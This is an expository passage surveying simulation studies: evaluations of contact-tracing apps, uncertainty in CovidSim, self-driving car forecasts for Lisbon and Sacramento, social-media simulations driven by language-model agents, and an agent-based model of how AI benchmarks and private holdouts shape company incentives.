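One estimate was calculated from the app's own records. The app had sent 1.7 million warnings, and about 6% of those who received one went on to test positive, so it had reached roughly 100,000 infected people. How many infections this prevented depends on how well those people isolated. In one survey, only 11% of people in quarantine reported following the rules properly, while other surveys found adherence above 80%. Wymant and colleagues assumed that quarantine prevented 61% of onward transmission. Including the chains of infection that would have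 followed, they estimated that the app averted 284,000 cases, with a range of 108,000 to 450,000.

They also compared neighbouring local authorities with different levels of uptake, which needs no assumption about quarantine. This comparison could mislead because cautious people both install apps and avoid crowds. Later uptake was associated with case numbers from before the app existed, so the researchers compared only neighbours with similar earlier case numbers, which removed the association. They estimated that the app averted 594,000 cases (317,000 to 914,000). This figure is too high if the matching missed some differences in caution. The earlier, lower estimate is too low if the app also encouraged users to keep their distance in the first place.

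About 1.9 million cases occurred in those months, so the estimates imply that the app prevented 13% or 24% of the cases that would otherwise have occurred. The Oxford model's forecast was reasonably close. In the Washington work, it had predicted that 30% uptake would avert about 20% of infections. The comparison is loose, because that forecast was for an American state and counted all infections, not just confirmed cases. Several researchers worked on both the model and the evaluation of the app.

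A software update in late October 2020 happened to provide stronger evidence that the app itself made the difference. *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023) reports that the update changed the app's settings, after which each infected user triggered 2.9 times as many warnings and the app's estimated effect rose by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. A difference in caution between areas would not naturally jump just when the app was updated.

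Kendall and colleagues estimate that the app averted about a million cases and 9,600 deaths in its first year. The estimate for cases has a wide range, from 450,000 to 1.4 million, largely because nobody knew what people did after a warning. The researchers assumed that users cut their risky contacts by 60% at first and by 40% after the Delta variant arrived, when public opinion and official advice had changed.

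Their records also show that a single figure for "uptake" leaves out differences in how people used the app and changes over time. Between 71 and 88% of active users had contact tracing switched on, and only about half of those who tested positive agreed to have their contacts warned. The number of active users rose to 18 million by early July 2021, after some venues had to start recording their visitors and the app offered a convenient way to check in. The app then sent out a surge of warnings, which the press called the "pingdemic". By late September, the number of users with tracing switched on had dropped from a peak of 13.9 million to 10.6 million.

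Evaluations elsewhere also found benefits at moderate or low uptake. *Evaluation of the effectiveness of Washington State's digital COVID-19 exposure notification system* estimates that the state's app averted 64,000 cases in the year from March 2021, with a range of 35,000 to 92,000. *The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app* reports a much smaller effect, with at most 10,894 infections averted from March to July 2021 in the six provinces that used the app most. Both estimates come from calculations similar to the NHS one, so they also depend on what people do after a warning.

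### How uncertainty grew in CovidSim

The evaluators' difficulty with behaviour also affected CovidSim, the most influential British epidemic model, which Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London had developed. *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, by Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues, examines how much the model's predictions depend on its 940 input parameters. The team varied 60 of the most critical parameters by up to 20%, according to *Multiple simulations best for Covid-19 predictions*, a press release from CWI, the Dutch research institute where Edeling worked.

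The output was most sensitive to 19 parameters, and the model magnified uncertainty about them by up to 300%. Exponential growth makes this kind of magnification easy. An epidemic that doubles every 3.5 days grows about 1,000-fold in 35 days, while one that doubles every 3 days grows about 3,250-fold. A 14% change in the doubling time has more than tripled the number of infections. (The Oxford team simulated both doubling times in its report to NHSX and treated 3.5 days as the optimistic one.)

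Medical Xpress' *Researchers find substantial uncertainties in COVID-19 pandemic simulations* (2021) reports that half of the overall variation came from just three parameters: the disease's latency period, the delay before an infected person isolates, and the effectiveness of social distancing. Laboratories and hospitals can narrow down the latency period as cases accumulate, because it is biological. The other two depend on what people are willing to do and can change from one month to the next.

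Edeling and colleagues recommended treating forecasts from models like CovidSim as weather forecasts are treated, by running the model many times and publishing the range of results. But CovidSim also fit their validation data poorly. A range produced by varying the parameters doesn't account for errors in the model's structure, such as a missing reason for people to change their behaviour.

### Lisbon without private cars

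Transport researchers had faced the same problem earlier with self-driving cars, which the public could not yet use. The International Transport Forum's *Urban Mobility System Upgrade* (2015) simulates Lisbon with shared self-driving cars in place of every private car and bus. Its synthetic population consists of trips instead of people. The researchers used a travel survey to generate the roughly 1.2 million trips made within the city on a weekday, each with a starting point, a destination and a time.

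Simple rules then assigned each trip to a form of transport. People walked or cycled if the distance was under a kilometre. They took the metro if both ends of the trip were near a station and the journey needed no more than one change. Everyone else ordered a self-driving car. A central dispatcher chose a car that could arrive within five minutes and whose detours would add no more than 20% to the journey time. "TaxiBots" carried several strangers at once, and "AutoVots" carried one passenger after another.

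The table gives the results for a weekday as percentages of the 203,000 cars and 3.8 million car-kilometres in Lisbon before the change.

| Scenario | Cars needed | Distance driven by car |
|---|---|---|
| TaxiBots, with metro | 10% | 106% |
| TaxiBots, no metro | 13% | 122% |
| AutoVots, with metro | 17% | 144% |
| AutoVots, no metro | 23% | 189% |
| Half TaxiBots, half private cars, with metro | 78% | 130% |
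| Half AutoVots, half private cars, no metro | 107% | 191% |

The number of cars fell mostly because the average car in Lisbon moved for only 50 minutes a day, and even in the morning peak only about 60,000 were on the road at once. When strangers also shared rides and more people took the metro, 21,000 cars were enough at the peak. None of the fleets needed on-street parking, and removing it would have freed almost a fifth of the city's street area.

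The distance driven rises because cars replace buses, drive empty to the next passenger and make detours. Former bus passengers account for about 30% of all car travel in the TaxiBot scenarios and nearly half in the AutoVot ones.

The main result, that nine out of ten cars could be removed, holds only if everyone gives up private cars at the same time. If half of car trips are still made in private cars, most of that reduction disappears and traffic grows. The International Transport Forum reported this prominently and warned that the transition would be hard to manage. It did not model what would persuade people to switch. In the mixed scenarios, the program assigned half the trips to private cars at random.

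The researchers ran each scenario only once, relying on the stability of the main results. With more than a million trips, chance probably matters little. A more serious limitation is that the trips are fixed in advance, so the simulated residents of Lisbon don't travel more often even though average waiting times fall by 85% or more.

### Sacramento with chauffeurs

In *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment*, Harb, Malik and colleagues (2022) tested how travel changes when nobody has to drive. They gave 43 households around Sacramento, California, a chauffeur for 60 hours a week, usually for one week. The chauffeur drove the household's own car and also took it out without passengers to fetch someone, run an errand or avoid a parking fee. The household still paid for fuel and parking. Trackers in the cars and on phones recorded travel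 during the chauffeured period and in ordinary weeks before and after it.

The distance these households travelled by car rose by 60%, or by 33% excluding trips with only the chauffeur on board. Use of public transport fell by 70%. Walking fell by 10%, which could easily be due to chance. Some of the extra travel was valuable. Retired people increased their distance by 121%, and older and disabled participants reported that they could go out at night or travel further than before. *Projecting Travelers into a World of Self-Driving Cars*, an earlier pilot study of 13 people by Harb, Xiao and colleagues, also found large increases in travel, particularly in evening and long trips.

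The exact size of the effect is uncertain. Of 862 households invited, 50 signed up, and 88% of the participants had a degree, compared with 29% of people in the region. People may also have travelled more than usual to make the most of a free chauffeur for a week. On the other hand, the service was limited to 60 hours, and only one of the 11 households with children sent a child out alone with the chauffeur. Earlier surveys and simulations had predicted increases in car travel of 1 to 79%, depending on their assumptions, so even a small experiment adds a good deal of information.

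These results concern private self-driving cars, so they don't refute the Lisbon figures for shared ones. An owner can send a car home empty for little more than the cost of fuel, whereas customers of a shared fleet pay for each ride and the company has a strong reason to limit empty driving. But the chauffeur results undermine the assumption that trips stay the same when travel becomes easier, which matters for shared fleets too. If people in Lisbon had travelled even 10% more because waits were shorter, the 6% increase in traffic in the best scenario could easily have doubled.

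Commercial robotaxis offer a more direct test. Each car serves many customers in turn, which makes robotaxis closer to AutoVots than to TaxiBots, and they operate among private cars and buses instead of replacing them. The relevant Lisbon forecasts are therefore the mixed ones, where traffic grew by 30 to 91%. Checking these forecasts requires operating data on how far the cars drive empty and surveys of whether passengers would otherwise have driven, taken a bus or stayed at home, because ride counts don't measure either.

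### Where the forecasts held

The app forecasts correctly predicted that partial uptake would help, and roughly how much. Nobody has tested the claim that 56% uptake would stop the epidemic, because use in England and Wales stayed far below that. The app launched there also waited for a positive test before alerting contacts, which the Oxford team had found less effective. The Lisbon calculation that a shared fleet needs far fewer cars is probably sound for a fixed set of trips. The traffic forecast is more doubtful because it depends directly on how many trips people make.

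Adoption and behaviour were weak points in both cases because the data behind a synthetic population are collected before the technology exists. Modellers can use a census and a contact survey to establish who meets whom, and a travel survey to establish who goes where, but they have to supply their own estimates of how many people will install an app, obey it or give up a car. These numbers may also change over time. In the summer of 2021, rising infections led to more warnings, which seem to have driven users away just when the app was most needed. A model with a fixed level of uptake cannot produce that feedback, however accurately it reproduces the ages and households of the population.

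Modellers can at least prepare for a wrong guess about uptake by simulating a range of levels. In 2020, the Oxford team simulated uptake from none to all smartphone owners in steps of five percentage points, so its charts already covered the level that England and Wales eventually reached.

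## Language models standing in for people: testing social media designs

The contact-tracing models had realistic ages and households, but their builders still had to guess how people would react to a warning. Since about 2023, some researchers have tried to simulate such reactions with language-model agents. Social media suits this approach because users mostly read and write text. Researchers also have few alternatives, since large platforms have restricted access to their data and most outsiders cannot experiment on real feeds.

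### How a language-model agent decides

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) set out a design that later simulations adapted. It describes a small simulated town of 25 agents, all run by GPT-3.5. A language model stores nothing about an agent between requests, so the surrounding program has to supply the agent's memory.

Each agent starts with a one-paragraph persona. John Lin's persona describes a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves his family and discusses local politics with his colleague Tom. The program splits the paragraph into separate memories in a memory store, then adds a line of text to the store for everything the agent does or notices, including details such as an empty refrigerator.

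The store soon outgrows what fits in a prompt, so the program gives every memory a score and shows the model only the highest-scoring ones:

$$\text{score} = \text{recency} + \text{importance} + \text{relevance}$$

Recency is $0.995^h$, where $h$ is the number of simulated hours since the program last retrieved the memory. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives each new memory (2 for cleaning a room, 8 for asking a crush out on a date). Relevance measures how close in meaning the memory is to the current situation. The program rescales each of the three to run from 0 to 1, then adds them.

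In this invented example, John sees his son Eddy out for a walk and has only three memories:

| Memory | Hours since last retrieved | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eddy is composing a piece for class | 9 | 5 | 0.8 | 2.46 |
| Tom dislikes a candidate for mayor | 30 | 6 | 0.3 | 1.17 |
| John restocked a shelf | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.00 |

The composition's rescaled scores are 0.71 for recency, 0.75 for importance and 1 for relevance. It ranks above a more recent memory and a more important one because it is by far the most relevant.

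Two further routines, reflection and planning, add to the memory store. Two or three times a simulated day, the model reflects by reading the agent's 100 latest memories, proposing questions about them and drawing general conclusions. When Park and colleagues asked Klaus, a simulated student, whom he would most like to spend an hour with, he chose the dormitory neighbour he ran into most often if he had no reflections, but Maria, who shares his interest in research, if he did. In planning, the model drafts the agent's day in five to eight chunks and then divides these into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, Klaus would eat lunch at 12:00 and again at 12:30 and 1:00.

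One decision of John Lin's shows how the parts fit together. It is 4:56 pm, and he has come home early.

1. John sees Eddy taking a short walk, and the program stores the observation.
2. The program searches John's memories for his relationship to Eddy and for what Eddy is doing. The model summarises the results: Eddy is his son, has a composition to write for class, and likes to walk in the garden when he is thinking about music.
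3. The program sends the model a description of John, the time, the observation and this summary, and asks whether John should react.
4. The model suggests that John could ask about the composition. The program then has it rewrite John's plan from that moment on.
5. A further request produces the words of John's question. For Eddy the question is a new event, so the program searches his memories in turn, and he replies that walking clears his head.

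### What the language model adds and what it costs

Language-model agents can do things that no one wrote a rule for, such as a father asking about homework. They can also exchange arguments, whereas fixed-rule agents usually exchange numbers. Park and colleagues gave one agent, Isabella, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days, word of it reached 12 other agents, one of whom invited her crush, and five guests came. Of the seven who heard about the party but did not come, four told the researchers they were interested but had never planned to go.

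When a language model drives the agents, researchers can no longer trace an action back to a rule. The simulation also cost thousands of dollars and took several days to run. The agents bring in material from the model's training, as when one described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *The Wealth of Nations*. Training had also made them agreeable, which is a particular problem for studying quarrels on social media. Isabella, for example, rarely turned down suggestions for her party, even a professional networking event.

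One hundred people ranked the agents' answers to interview questions by believability. The full design's answers ranked above those from versions without reflection, planning or memory, and above answers that paid workers had written in character. But the ranking does not establish that personas match actual individuals, because an answer can be believable without being what a real pharmacist would say.

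### From 25 agents to a million

*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) scaled the idea up to a simulator of X and Reddit with up to a million agents. The simulator includes a recommendation system, 21 possible actions and a network that changes as agents follow one another. To keep costs down, it uses a small language model and activates only some agents at each step. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes large simulations as a trade-off between computing power, running time, the number of agents and how accurately each one behaves.

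The million-agent experiment compared the spread of four true news stories with four false versions the researchers had made up. Agents wrote more posts related to the false ones. The run took a week on 24 high-end processors and covered 60 steps, which represents three hours at the simulator's usual pace. An ordinary agent had a 1% chance of being active at each step, so more than half of the million probably never did anything. Yang and colleagues did not compare the result with real posts about the same stories.

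Their comparisons with data used far fewer agents. In one, they recreated 198 Twitter rumours, each with the profiles and follow links of 100 to 700 real users. The simulated rumours reached about as many people as the real ones, with a typical error of around 30%, but the chains of reposts were shorter. Yang and colleagues suspect this was because their recommendation system and user profiles were too simple.

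They also repeated an experiment in which researchers had given online comments a first like or dislike. After a first like, agents and people behaved similarly. After a first dislike, people tended to push the score back up, whereas agents added more dislikes. A company that used these agents to test a dislike button would therefore probably overestimate pile-ons.

*AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) simulated more of daily life. It gives its agents emotions and needs, and they can travel around a city, work, spend money and send messages. Researchers can test content moderation with a "supervisor" program that filters messages or blocks users. Over 10,000 agents produced 5 million interactions with one another and their surroundings, in experiments on polarisation, inflammatory messages, a universal basic income and hurricanes. A 2026 version by Piao and colleagues adds urban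 sustainability to these topics.

Piao and colleagues report that the outcomes agree with real-world experiments. This is encouraging, but less so if the language model's training data included descriptions of those experiments.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *A Parallelized Framework for Simulating Large-Scale LLM Agents*, ran 30,000 AgentSociety agents slightly faster than real time, with five simulated minutes taking a little over four. Each agent made about one request to the language model per round, whereas John Lin needed several to ask his son about his homework. The average prompt was about 350 tokens (words or pieces of words).

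### Three ways to rank a feed

*Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models* (Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a feed could get political opponents to talk to each other without making them ruder. The researchers based 500 personas on Twitter users in the 2020 American National Election Study, a large survey of political attitudes. GPT-3.5 then shared news, liked posts and commented as these personas for roughly one simulated day in July 2020.

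The researchers compared three feeds. The first showed the posts with the most likes and comments from the 30 accounts each agent followed, which mostly had similar politics. The second showed the most popular posts from anyone. The third was a "bridging" feed, which favoured posts with many likes from supporters of the party opposed to the author's.

An automated tool scored how toxic the conversation was. To measure contact between the parties, the researchers used the E–I index:

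$$\text{E–I index} = \frac{E-I}{E+I}$$

$E$ is the number of interactions across party lines and $I$ is the number within a party, so an index of −1 means no interactions cross party lines and 0 means half do. The table converts the index into percentages.

| Feed | Toxicity | Comments across party lines | Likes across party lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed accounts | 0.09 | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| Popular posts from anyone | 0.13 | 15% | 11% |
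| Bridging | 0.07 | 66.5% | 41% |

On the second feed, agents reacted to upsetting posts from the other side, and their reactions made those posts more prominent. The bridging feed showed posts on subjects that cut across the divide, such as LGBTQ representation in country music.

Part of the bridging feed's success follows from its design, because a feed that promotes posts with cross-party likes will tend to collect more of those likes. The low toxicity is more informative, since the feed did not select for it. Törnberg and colleagues warn that language models are more polite than real users, but toxicity on the second feed was close to the average for American tweets, which is some reassurance. They also report a single figure for each feed, with no range across runs, so the gap between 0.07 and 0.09 could be noise.

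### Six attempts to fix a platform

The 2023 study fixed the agents' follow links from the start, but *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) let agents add links as the simulation ran. It again used 500 personas from the election survey, this time with GPT-4o-mini making the decisions. At each of 10,000 steps, the program picked a random agent, and that agent could post about a news item, repost something or follow another user. The agent's timeline held ten posts, with five from accounts it followed and five popular ones from accounts it did not.

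Over five runs, this bare platform developed three familiar problems. The first was echo chambers, with only about 8% of follow links crossing political lines. The second was highly concentrated attention, with the top tenth of users having 75 to 80% of all followers. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and 1 when one user has everything, was 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts.

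The third problem, the amplification of extreme voices, was much weaker. The correlation between how partisan agents were and how many followers they had averaged 0.11, so partisanship accounted for about 1% of the variation in follower counts. In one run the correlation was only 0.01. Two other language models produced the same broad patterns.

Larooij and Törnberg then tried six changes, the first four of which affected only the five posts from accounts the agent did not follow:

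| Change | Echo chambers | Concentration of attention | Extreme voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the newest posts first | Not reduced | Gini fell to 0.51 for followers and 0.73 for reposts | Amplified more |
| Favour posts with few reposts | No measurable change | Fell somewhat | No measurable change |
| Favour posts by political opponents | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Favour posts that show empathy and reasoning | Cross-party links rose to 13% | Rose slightly | Amplified much less |
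| Hide follower and repost counts | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Hide biographies | Little change | Rose slightly | Little change |

Showing the newest posts first stopped popular posts from getting extra exposure and growing even more popular. The most-followed agent ended up with an average of 56 followers instead of 203. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts gained influence because they stood out more in an unfiltered feed. Favouring empathy and reasoning had a different drawback, as much of the attention went to a small set of high-scoring posts.

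This feature is also called bridging, but it ranked posts by their wording, whereas the 2023 version ranked them by who had liked them. The studies also measured different outcomes, commenting on opponents' posts and following their authors, and agents may comment without following. The large effect in 2023 and the modest one in 2025 are therefore compatible.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems may lie in the basic structure of social media. People repost what provokes them, reposts introduce new accounts to their followers, and the network grows around whatever spread. They say this happens even without recommendation algorithms. But half of every timeline in their basic version consisted of popular posts by strangers, which is a simple recommendation algorithm. Removing it reduced the concentration of attention more than any other change, which suggests that the algorithm was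 an important cause of that concentration.

Their argument is stronger for echo chambers, which survived all six changes. But these echo chambers may partly result from the language model. An agent with its party written into its persona may stick to that party more rigidly than a person who uses social media for non-political reasons, such as reading about baseball. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* that merely rewriting the personas from bullet points into prose changed the pattern of interaction in another simulated echo chamber.

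Larooij and Törnberg made each change more drastic than a company plausibly would, and they treat the small effects as upper bounds on what a company could achieve. But if the agents are more rigid than real users, the real effects could exceed those bounds.

### Experiments on real feeds

Researchers working with Meta changed the feeds of consenting users around the 2020 US election and published the results in 2023. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues showed Facebook and Instagram users the newest posts first for three months. The users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues showed Facebook users less content from like-minded sources, and another team led by Guess removed reshared posts. Neither change had a detectable effect on political opinions.

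Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) did find an effect in an experiment on X. They used a browser extension to rerank feeds without the company's help, moving posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards political opponents up or down. Over ten days, participants' feelings towards the opposing party became about two points warmer on a 100-point scale if they saw less of this material, and about two points colder if they saw more.

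It is tempting to take the Meta results as confirmation of Larooij and Törnberg's pessimism, or Piccardi and colleagues' result as support for bridging feeds. However, the simulations and the field experiments measured different things:

| Change to the feed | Outcomes in the simulations | Outcomes in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | Follow links, concentration of attention, influence of extreme users | Time spent, political attitudes |
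| More from opponents, or less from like-minded sources | Same as above | Political attitudes |
| More constructive or less hostile posts | Follow links, influence of extreme users, toxicity, cross-party comments | Feelings about the opposing party |

The agents in Larooij and Törnberg's simulation were given political views from a survey and kept them throughout, so no change to the feed could have made them more or less partisan. The field experiments changed the feeds of only some users, so they could not show how a whole network would reorganise if the platform changed for everybody. Törnberg and colleagues gave this limitation as a reason to use simulations. A platform might concentrate attention on a few users without changing attitudes, and neither kind of study could test both effects.

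The two can be compared on how active people are. Real users did less with a newest-first feed, while the simulated ones were about as active as before. But in every version of the simulation, posts and reposts add up to 100% of the agents' main actions, allowing for rounding, and agents have no way to close the app as a bored user would. This gap in the model doesn't refute its findings about the network, but a company that relied on it could choose a design that drives users away.

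### Matching a simulation to a field experiment

Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, made a more direct comparison. They built on OASIS to test ways of getting people to engage with reliable news. They analysed 13,835 agents, each of which saw 20 feeds of 40 real tweets and could like, comment, repost or follow. Agents in the control group engaged with news 0.027 times per feed. The other groups' feeds contained extra news:

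| Change | News engagements per feed |
|---|---|
| Two news posts added | 0.227 |
| Four news posts added | 0.363 |
| Two added, under a celebrity's name | 0.347 |
| Two added, near the top of the feed | 1.618 |

Li and colleagues used a YouTube experiment by Yu and others (2024) as a human benchmark. In that experiment, the share of news rose by 11.99 percentage points in people's recommendations and by 16.29 points in what they watched, or 1.36 points of watching for each point of exposure. In the simulation, adding two posts raised the share of news by 4.93 points in the feed and by 6.55 points in engagement, a ratio of 1.33. With four posts, the ratio was 1.11.

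The first two ratios are very close, but one measures watching videos and the other measures liking, commenting, reposting and following. People can watch the news regularly without ever commenting on it, so Li and colleagues present the match as initial evidence. The agents also reacted to a fixed set of tweets and not to one another, so the comparison did not test interaction among users, which is what artificial societies are meant to study.

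The largest effect, from moving news near the top of the feed, had no human benchmark. It may be partly an artefact of how the language model processes the feed. In the control group, 70% of engagements went to the first three of the 40 posts. People also favour the top of a feed, but they scroll through it. The model receives the whole feed as one long text, and language models can give undue weight to the beginning of a text.

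Li and colleagues propose running the simulation first and then testing its predictions on people. The prediction about the position of news in the feed would be a good one to test first. A browser extension like the one Piccardi and colleagues used could move news to the top of real users' feeds on X and count the same likes, comments, reposts and follows.

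## Language models playing AI companies, evaluators and regulators

A language-model agent can also represent an institution, such as a company's strategy team or a regulator. Institutions base many decisions on reports, news and figures, which a language model can read too. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* to study benchmarks, the standard tests on which companies compare their AI models. Benchmark scores influence which model customers choose, where investors put their money and what developers work on next. A developer can therefore gain by improving whatever the tests measure, even if its users need something else.

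A common remedy is a private holdout, in which the evaluator keeps the test questions secret. Dave and colleagues asked whether private benchmarks track users' satisfaction more closely than public ones once companies, customers, funders and a regulator have had time to react.

### Who decides, and what they can see

The simulation is a hybrid. Language models make the strategic choices, while fixed rules calculate scores, market shares and the growth of capabilities.

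| Actor | Who decides | Main information |
|---|---|---|
| Six AI companies | Language model | Scores, news, own market share and incidents, a rough ranking of users' needs |
| Four types of funder | Language model | Scores, market shares, incidents, regulatory actions, other funders' choices |
| One regulator | Language model | Scores, market shares, incidents, news, company announcements |
| One evaluator | Rules | Noisy measurements of each company's capabilities |
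| One media outlet | Rules | Scores, incidents, regulatory actions, funding, company announcements |
| 51 customer segments | Rules | Scores, news, their own experience |

The funders are venture capitalists, corporations, governments and foundations. The customer segments combine 17 kinds of use, such as software development or legal work, with different attitudes to leaderboards, cost and switching. No prompt contains a company's true capabilities or the exact mix of skills a benchmark measures. The companies' names, such as Orion Labs and Apex AI, are invented to keep the language model from drawing on the reputations of real companies.

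Dave and colleagues also built a version in which every decision follows rules. For example, a company in that version moves money from research to safety after an incident, then gradually moves it back. Comparing the two versions helps show whether a result depends on the language model.

### One simulated month

A run has 40 rounds, each representing a month:

1. Each company decides whether to spend more or less on research, safety and its product, and which benchmarks to prioritise. The program averages its budget over three months and updates its capabilities.
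2. The evaluator tests the companies and publishes the scores.
3. The program adjusts each company's estimate of what the benchmarks measure, based on how far its scores differed from what it expected.
4. Incidents occur at random, less often at companies that spend a larger share on safety. The media outlet reports the month's events.
5. Customers stay or switch, the regulator chooses whether to intervene, and funders allocate money. Funding and penalties reach the companies the following month.

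Chance has large effects in this market. Across 50 runs with language models, Orion Labs' final market share ranged from 7% to 81%. In the five runs where it had a critical incident in month 7, its final share never exceeded 44%. Runs with the same seed have the same early incidents, so the researchers compared conditions seed by seed.

### When a score rises and satisfaction does not

Each company $p$ has a capability vector $\mathbf{c}_p$, a list of six numbers between 0 and 1 for reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic ability (carrying out tasks with tools). Each benchmark $b$ has hidden weights $\mathbf{w}_b$ for the same six skills, which add up to 1. In month $t$, the evaluator draws a noisy measurement and publishes the company's best result so far:

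$$\tilde{s}_{p,b,t} \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mathbf{c}_p\cdot\mathbf{w}_b,\ \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n_b}\right), \qquad \hat{s}_{p,b,t} = \max\left(\hat{s}_{p,b,t-1},\ \tilde{s}_{p,b,t}\right)$$

The product $\mathbf{c}_p\cdot\mathbf{w}_b$ multiplies each capability by its weight and adds the results. The noise shrinks as the number of questions, $n_b$, grows. A published score can never fall, so a lucky result stays on the leaderboard.

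Customer satisfaction depends on the same true capabilities, but weighted by what each customer segment needs. The gap is the published score minus average satisfaction, where the average gives more weight to larger segments and to segments whose needs resemble the benchmark.

Here is an invented example with only two skills, reasoning and communication, and no noise. A benchmark weights them 0.8 and 0.2, while customers' needs are 0.25 and 0.75. A company that starts at 0.5 on both has a score of 0.50 and a satisfaction of 0.50. It then retunes its model, which raises reasoning to 0.8 but lowers communication to 0.4:

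- Score: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72
- Satisfaction: 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.50

The score has risen by 0.22, but customers are no better off. In the full simulation, investment raises some capabilities without lowering others, so customers usually also gain, but less than they would if companies invested according to customers' needs.

### Public against private benchmarks

The experiment used 13 benchmarks patterned on real ones. Dave and colleagues assumed that a private benchmark weights skills somewhat differently from its public version and reports results every three months instead of monthly. They compared five conditions: all benchmarks public, all private, all partly private, a mixture, and a control with the private reporting schedule but unchanged skill weights. Each condition had 50 rule-based runs, 10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and three each with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5.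 A Sonnet run cost one or two dollars, about a thousand times as much as a rule-based run.

With Sonnet, making every benchmark private shrank the gap on 10 of the 13, including those for coding, scientific reasoning and advanced mathematics. It widened the gap on Instruction Following, Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning in all 10 seeds. In the rule-based version, the gap on the same three widened in at least 96% of seeds, and the gap on Adversarial Robustness widened slightly on average. In the control condition, the gap on each benchmark widened in 40 to 70% of seeds, about what chance would produce, so the changed weights were responsible rather than the slower reporting.

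The retuned company from the example shows how the same policy can have opposite effects. Suppose that going private moves 0.2 of each benchmark's weight to the other skill:

| Benchmark | Weights (reasoning, communication) | Score | Satisfaction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, public | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Reasoning, private | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Communication, public | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.50 | −0.02 |
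| Communication, private | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.06 |

The private reasoning test puts more weight on the company's weaker skill, which brings the score closer to satisfaction. The private communication test credits the company for its strong reasoning, so the score is too high.

The gap for Clinical Reasoning widened in the second way. This benchmark mostly measures knowledge, but the 13 benchmarks together put more weight on reasoning, and the companies had invested accordingly. The private version shifted credit from knowledge to reasoning, which raised scores without making the models better for medical users. This effect depends on which other benchmarks exist. When the researchers added a test of domain expertise to the opening set, the gaps for Clinical and Legal Reasoning never widened in the rule-based runs, though the gap for Instruction Following still did every time.

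### How much the agents' decisions mattered

The rule-based and Sonnet versions agreed on the direction of the change for 12 of the 13 benchmarks. Rule-based companies cannot tell whether a benchmark is public or private, so the result does not depend on a language model reading that label. In the Sonnet version, the companies' reasoning mentioned private benchmarks or their reporting delay in about a third of planning decisions, often as a reason not to overreact to flat scores. Both versions use the same scoring formula, so their agreement cannot validate the formula.

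Dave and colleagues tested the formula's role by taking the companies' capabilities at the end of the rule-based runs and scoring them with both sets of weights. The change in the gap is approximately

$$\Delta g = \mathbf{c}\cdot(\mathbf{w}_{\text{private}}-\mathbf{w}_{\text{public}})$$

which gives −0.08 and +0.08 for the two benchmarks in the example. This calculation reproduced the direction of the change on all 13 benchmarks and accounted for 93 to 96% of its size. The companies ended up with almost the same capabilities whether the tests were public or private. In the rule-based version, then, secrecy changed how the evaluator scored the models and hardly affected what the companies built. The researchers did not repeat this breakdown for the language-model runs, where companies might react more.

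The simulation was still needed to find out which skills would grow faster than others. The same calculation, using the companies' starting capabilities, gave the wrong direction for three benchmarks because the imbalance between skills only developed during the run.

Other checks showed that the language models' decisions could be unstable. In one check, the researchers announced that a rival had released a cheap, powerful open model. The companies repeated the news in their written reasoning but did not adjust their budgets consistently. In one run, four of the five closed companies raised the share of their spending that went to research by 3 to 9 percentage points. In three reruns, the changes in that share ranged from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 4.

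A small second experiment let the evaluator sell companies extra attempts and early access to new benchmarks. It was partly inspired by Meta, which privately tested 27 model variants on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. The market became more concentrated in the rule-based version and less so with Sonnet. The researchers treat this difference as only suggestive, because the rule-based effect was not statistically significant and Sonnet had only two pairs of runs.

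### What the researchers built in

Dave and colleagues say the simulation generates hypotheses and "predicts no real market". They could not compare its results with real outcomes, because nobody can observe companies' true capabilities or rerun the industry with different benchmarks.

The researchers also set many of the important numbers by hand. A simulated hospital system, for example, gives safety 48% of the weight in its needs. Surveys and adoption data informed which needs come first for each profession, but the exact weights are the researchers' judgment. Needs do not appear in the formula for the change in the gap, but they determine the gap at the start, and so whether a given change widens or narrows it. When the researchers counted only customers who care most about safety, the result reversed for four of the 13 benchmarks. The gap now widened for both coding tests and General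 Capability, and narrowed for Instruction Following.

The companies' pursuit of scores is also partly an assumption. When the program divides research among the six skills, it gives 80% of the weight to what the company believes benchmarks measure and 20% to what its customers seem to want. A language model playing a company can change its budget and its priorities among benchmarks, but not this split. The simulation therefore cannot show whether companies would choose to give benchmarks this much weight.

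Evaluators keep questions secret largely because a model that has seen the answers in training can score well without having the skill. The simulation does not model this effect directly. Its scores depend only on real capabilities, and the difference in weights stands in for memorisation along with other causes. A real private test would also remove the points gained by memorising, which could outweigh a shift in the mix of skills. The count of 10 benchmarks out of 13 is therefore weak evidence about real leaderboards. It is more useful as a reason for evaluators to check whether their private questions test the same mix of skills as their public ones.

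### Other simulated institutions

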